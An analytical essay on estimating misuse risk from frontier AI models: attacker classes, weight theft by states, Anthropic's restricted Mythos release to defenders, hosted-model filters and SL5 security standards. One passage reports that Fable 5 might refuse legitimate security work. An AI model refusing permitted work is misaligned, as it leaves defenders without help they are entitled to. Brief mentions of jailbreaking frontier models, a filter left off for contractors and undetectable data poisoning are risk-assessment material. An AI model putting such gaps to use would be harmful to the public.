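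Where the researchers could compare simulated experts with human ones, the simulated experts' probability estimates were also off, though only within 6% of the human estimates on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. If the estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage were all 70% too low, the true total would be about 37 times the estimated one. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their models also leave out how defenders would respond to AI, and the AI systems the researchers assessed are now about a year old.

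Like Righetti, they assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities. They say that the risk models could include a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, but they left it out because determined attackers could still jailbreak frontier models. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study of criminals who attack large companies, had shown how to divide one step into the chance of getting access and the chance of success given access. With actor-specific exposure, the chance of getting access has a separate value for each class of attacker.

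### Whether the numbers are too uncertain to use

Multiplying five guesses can produce an estimate that looks precise but is unreliable. Even the inputs that come from experiments are shaky. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that published uplift figures for biology often come from small samples and lack confidence intervals. Apparent differences between successive models, including a fall in uplift at Claude Opus 4.6, may be noise.

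Murray and colleagues reply that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "low" may have very different views about how often states would attack. If one writes down 0.0005 and the other 0.05, they can argue about the evidence for each figure.

Comparisons are also often more reliable than totals, because the same error affects both sides. Suppose lone actors' true attempt rate in the pathogen example could be ten times lower or higher than 0.005. The added risk given each class's exposure could then be anywhere from about 0.00017 to 0.0091, more than a fiftyfold range. But this risk would stay between 2% and 4% of the added risk from a full release. An assessor could be fairly confident that publishing the weights would be much worse than leaving them exposed mainly to states, even with little idea how often attacks would occur.

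This confidence depends on the exposure figures. If lone actors' exposure were 0.2 instead of 0.02, the class-by-class total would be about 20% of the full-release total. An assessor should therefore test a range of values for each input and spend the most effort on the inputs that could reverse the decision.

### How averages can hide rare disasters

An average can give a poor idea of what might happen. If 99 out of 100 successful pathogen attacks each killed 10,000 people and the other one killed 100 million, the average would be about 1 million deaths. No attack would kill close to that number, and the one large attack would account for 99% of the expected deaths.

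Rare, very deadly epidemics account for much of the average death toll in Righetti's sources on past epidemics. Most of these sources imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. When he excludes epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

His headline figures may also understate the average. A 1.05% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people on average comes to about 26,000 deaths a year, but he reports 14,000, apparently because he uses the median of his simulations, which extreme outcomes barely affect. A government that wants to minimise expected deaths should use the mean.

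Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has a similar weakness, because experts find it hard to allow for extreme damage when they estimate an average. They suggest modelling the extremes separately and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount. In the example with 100 attacks, if the yearly chance of an extra successful attack were about 1 in 1,000, the yearly chance of one that kills 100 million people would be about 1 in 100,000.

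An assessor should estimate these chances for each class, because the class that carries out the most attacks may not carry out the worst ones. Lone actors might cause most of the extra attacks with known pathogens, while states might be the only attackers able to develop something far deadlier.

### When classes for theft don't match classes for misuse

RAND's grades suit the exposure term but not the rest of the formula. The criminals and well-resourced terrorists in OC3 may be equally likely to get the model, but they attempt biological attacks at very different rates.

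The pathogen example has no row for such terrorists. Suppose there are five groups, each with the same exposure and uplift as the criminals but an attempt rate of 0.05. They would add 0.001 to the total, doubling it. Averaging their attempt rate with the criminals' would give the same total but hide that five of the 105 groups account for nearly all the risk from OC3 attackers.

Averages can also make the total wrong when the people who are best at getting the model also gain the most from it. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 lone actors have an exposure of 0.5 and an uplift of 30 percentage points, perhaps because they know both AI and biology. The other 990 have an exposure of about 0.015 and an uplift of about 0.6 points. The class averages are still roughly 0.02 for exposure and 0.9 points for uplift, but the added risk from lone actors is about 0.008, nearly nine times the 0.0009 in the table.

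Murray and colleagues apply RAND's grades to misuse by defining an OC3 attacker as one whose operations reach OC3 at most. This works fairly well for hacking, because stealing a model and attacking a company take similar skills. It works much less well for biology, because a brilliant hacker may know nothing about viruses. Righetti's groups depend on education, so they help a lot in judging who could make a virus but little in judging who could steal a model.

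An assessor can start with classes based on misuse and estimate each one's exposure from the kinds of thief it contains. If a tenth of a class consists of insiders with an exposure of 0.3 and the rest have an exposure of 0.01, the class's average exposure is about 0.04. The assessor should then check whether the insiders also differ in their attempt rate, uplift or likely harm, and give them their own row if they do.

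## What the estimate means for withholding and protecting a model

Keeping a model from the public can still be worthwhile even if a hostile state may already have it. In the invented pathogen example, the added risk rose by only 2% when every top state was assumed to have the model, but it rose 46-fold with a full release, which would also reach criminals and lone actors.

The best argument against withholding a model is that it also keeps the model from defenders. If a state has stolen a model that finds software flaws and a software company can't use it, the state can search the company's products with a better tool than the company has.

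A developer can meet both concerns by letting selected defenders use the model on its own servers. Suppose that a state with the model would do 10 units of harm if defenders lacked it and 4 units if they had it. Criminals with the model would do 12 units of harm even against those defenders, and there is a 5% chance that criminals get hold of the defenders' access. (All these figures are invented.)

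| Who gets the model | Expected harm if the state doesn't have it | Expected harm if there is an 80% chance that the state has it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody outside the developer | 0 | 8 |
| Selected defenders | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Everyone | 16 | 16 |

Giving the model to selected defenders does less harm than keeping it private if there is more than a 10% chance that the state has it. Publishing is the worst choice in both columns because it gives the model to both the criminals and the state. A likely theft is therefore a good reason to give defenders the model but a poor reason to publish it. Publishing could still be the best choice if it protected many defenders whom the developer would never have selected.

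### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is the clearest example of a restricted release. In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They all use the model through Anthropic or a cloud provider, so none of them holds the weights.

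Anthropic restricted the model because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who wouldn't use them safely, and wanted defenders to have a head start.

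The announcement named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of cyberattacks, but it didn't discuss whether a state might already have stolen Mythos Preview. Anthropic's security team was worried about theft at the time, having concluded by early April that Mythos was "capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers" (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Anthropic could have cited the risk of theft as another argument for the project, because a state with a stolen copy could start attacking at once, months before rival developers caught up.

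In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

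Anthropic declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders can't check which important software the project leaves out. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access. Some defenders may have got in through better lobbying rather than because an attack on them would do more harm.

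### Defenders who are left out

Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. The roughly 200 organisations with access in June were at most 0.1% of that number. The project protects far more people than those with access, because when Microsoft fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the update gets the fix. It does much less for organisations that write their own software.

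Finding flaws also doesn't make anyone safer until somebody fixes them. By June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and fixing them had become the bottleneck. Three security organisations concluded in a joint report, quoted by CyberScoop, that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. Giving the model to more organisations would therefore help less than it seems unless they also had people to fix the flaws it found.

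Anthropic has since moved towards letting defenders apply for access. On 6 October 2026, it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved security professionals models with fewer filters. The programme now has three tiers and includes Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is also offering $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

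OpenAI restricts abilities in a similar way. Axios reported in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, the first model to cross the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. The more widely released version refuses advanced hacking requests. The threshold depends on what the model can do, so the reason for the restriction is the same whether or not a state has a copy.

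The US government briefly restricted access by nationality instead. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an order on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic had to switch off both models for every customer. Customers were using Fable 5 again by the end of August. Nationality is a poor guide to what people can or want to do with a model, and the order covered foreign water companies as well as foreign spies.

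Withholding also becomes less useful with time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that open models such as GLM 5.3 are already as capable as Mythos 5. If so, withholding Mythos 5 does little to stop criminals. But open models typically did worse than Mythos in Anthropic's tests, so Mythos 5 may still offer criminals capabilities they can't yet get from open models.

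### Whether filters on the hosted model still matter

If a state steals a model but doesn't pass it on, filters and account checks on the hosted version remain almost as effective against criminals and lone actors. Most of these attackers can't steal the weights themselves, so they have to use the hosted version or a weaker open model.

Some checks work only if the developer keeps records. Anthropic plans to store data from its most capable models for 30 days because a hacking campaign or a weapons project may consist of requests that look harmless one at a time. It says it has caught several attacks made from stolen customer accounts only by looking across many requests. The plan applies even to customers who want Anthropic to store nothing, and the blogger expects some heavily regulated ones to leave.

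Filters also hinder honest work. When Anthropic released Fable 5, a product manager told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the model might refuse some legitimate security work. Removing the filters for everyone would solve this but also help criminals, so it makes more sense to remove them only for defenders whose identity and work the developer has checked.

These benefits depend on the filters being switched on. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that about 50,000 contractors had used its models without biological filters over eleven months because of a setting meant only for internal use. Many of the firms that had vetted the contractors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", according to Anthropic's report, as quoted by The Next Web. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these firms,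 which would have let them use the unfiltered models without stealing anything.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had typed for misuse. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly worrying misuse.

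Anthropic is also reassured that most of the conversations were short. But the contractors had about 133 million exchanges, an average of roughly 2,700 each, so a contractor could have spread the dozens of answers an amateur would need over many short conversations. The search of what people typed is better evidence, although it could have missed questions that looked harmless on their own.

It was also unlikely that any of the contractors wanted to start an epidemic. In Righetti's central estimate, 0.06 in every million science and engineering graduates would try to start one each year if they had AI's help. At that rate, 50,000 people would make about 0.003 attempts a year. The figure would be higher if attackers had taken the jobs to get unfiltered access, but they would first have had to find out that the filters were off.

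It is more worrying that Anthropic had misjudged who could use its models without filters. It hadn't considered the contractors' platforms in its February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic now thinks the risk from its models at that time was "low" rather than "very low", and that it is more likely to have other gaps it doesn't know about.

An assessor can allow for undiscovered gaps when estimating exposure. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a gap that gives 5% of lone actors unfiltered access. In the pathogen example, that would raise lone actors' exposure by 0.005, from 0.02 to 0.025, and the total added risk by about 23%. If every top state were certain to have the model, the total would rise by far less. (The figures are invented.) Preventing such a gap also takes much less work than keeping out a state, because it mainly requires correct settings and an alarm that goes off when a filter stops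 working.

### What it would take to keep states out

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what a developer would need to reach SL5, RAND's highest level of protection. The task force behind the standard wants frontier developers to be able to protect their models against states by 2028 or 2029. A developer that had prepared could then switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The first draft, dated March 2026, concentrates on measures that developers have to plan years ahead.

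| Area | Main measures | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | No connection to outside networks. Weights stay in isolated enclaves, each in a single facility, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave | Training one model across several sites may become impractical |
| Buildings | Construction based on US standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with radio shielding, no wireless devices and interlocking doors | Developers have to include much of this when they design the building |
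| Chips | Processors that keep weights secret even if an attacker controls the host computer or tampers with the hardware | Current commercial chips fall short, and new security features take years to develop |
| Staff | Five levels of vetting and monitoring, and at least two authorised people present in secure areas | Private companies may be unable to vet people well enough to stop foreign spies |
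| Supplies and data | Checks on suppliers and components, and screening of all outside data for hidden attacks | Nobody can yet reliably detect data that a skilled attacker has designed to corrupt a model |

These measures would slow research. Staff couldn't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because every program there would need testing and a cryptographic signature first. Experiments that don't need direct access to the weights could run under looser rules elsewhere on the closed network.

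Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer that is close to fully automating AI research. Such a developer might earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it. The design suits a model like Anthropic's Model 2 much better than Fable 5, because a model on a network with no outside connection can't answer customers over the internet. A developer that wanted this protection might have to use its strongest model only internally and sell a weaker one.

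Thiergart and colleagues thank Anthropic's Jason Clinton and OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, among others, for their contributions. They add that contributors don't necessarily endorse the draft, so these contributions aren't evidence that either company has decided to reach SL5.

Some of the people who devised RAND's levels have proposed a national effort led by the White House, in a paper published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. They argue that companies will spend too little on security because most of the harm from a theft would fall on others, and because a company that spent heavily could fall behind competitors that did not.

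Under the proposal, the National Security Agency would help developers find weaknesses in their software, and government agencies would fund research on more secure chips. The government would first build small pilot data centres that run models but don't train them. In an emergency, these could also house a model that was discovered to be dangerous only after it had been trained. Full-scale SL5 data centres would follow, which the government would own and run jointly with companies. Every three months, American intelligence and military hackers would test important AI systems by attacking them, sometimes starting with an employee's login details.

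The full-scale data centres alone would cost tens of billions of dollars. Suppose they cost $30 billion and cut the chance that a state steals a model from 80% to 10%. They would be worth building if the theft would do more than about $43 billion of harm. If they protected ten models in turn, that threshold would fall to about $4.3 billion per theft. (Apart from the rough cost, these figures are invented.) The benefit would be smaller if states could still steal a similar model from another developer.

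A developer that has prepared for SL5 also has to start switching to it early enough. If the switch takes six months, the developer has to decide to switch six months before it has a model that states would make a top priority to steal.

Developers can make theft harder in the meantime. Starting in April 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. It cut the number of accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic that hadn't been approved. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. These measures should help mainly against criminals and some insiders.

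### Whether judging by class excuses weak security

Critics can object that judging exposure by class lets a developer ignore the attackers who are hardest to stop. The developer can report good protection against criminals, declare states out of scope and call the overall result acceptable. thezvi calls Anthropic's exclusion of state attackers "No good" and thinks it would be extremely bad if someone stole Model 2.

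Defenders of the practice can reply that it makes the developer admit the weakness in public. If a developer simply called its weights "secure", governments and customers would have less reason to ask about theft by states. The blogger who wrote about the August Risk Report credits Anthropic for naming such theft as out of scope "rather than papering over it".

But an admission doesn't improve security by itself. Anthropic has excluded targeted attacks by states since October 2024, and thezvi sees only marginal progress on its preparations for models that can automate AI research. Those preparations include its plan for stronger security.

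For the reply to hold, a developer would have to publish estimates along with its list of excluded attackers. For each important model, it should estimate the chance that each excluded class already has the weights and the chance that a serious attempt by that class would succeed. It should also include the harm from those classes in its overall risk rating. If its security isn't meant to stop states and its rating leaves them out too, the model looks safer than it is.

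The developer should also say what would end the exclusion, for example a level of ability at which it would stop training a model until it could protect the weights against states. It should give a date and a budget for that protection, so outsiders can see whether it is on schedule. Without these commitments, a developer could repeat the same admission every year while its models became more valuable to steal.

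A state would learn little from estimates like these that it couldn't learn by attempting an attack, but details of particular weaknesses could help an attacker. In its August report, Anthropic lists ten controls that protect its model weights and withholds caveats about six of them, without saying which six. That may be sensible, but it means readers can't judge how much protection any one control provides.

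An independent reviewer could read the full version and publish a judgement on whether the developer's estimates are reasonable. METR did something similar for the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, although that review didn't cover the security of the weights. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports but hadn't requested one for the August report. thezvi thinks the Trust should at least do so for the next report.
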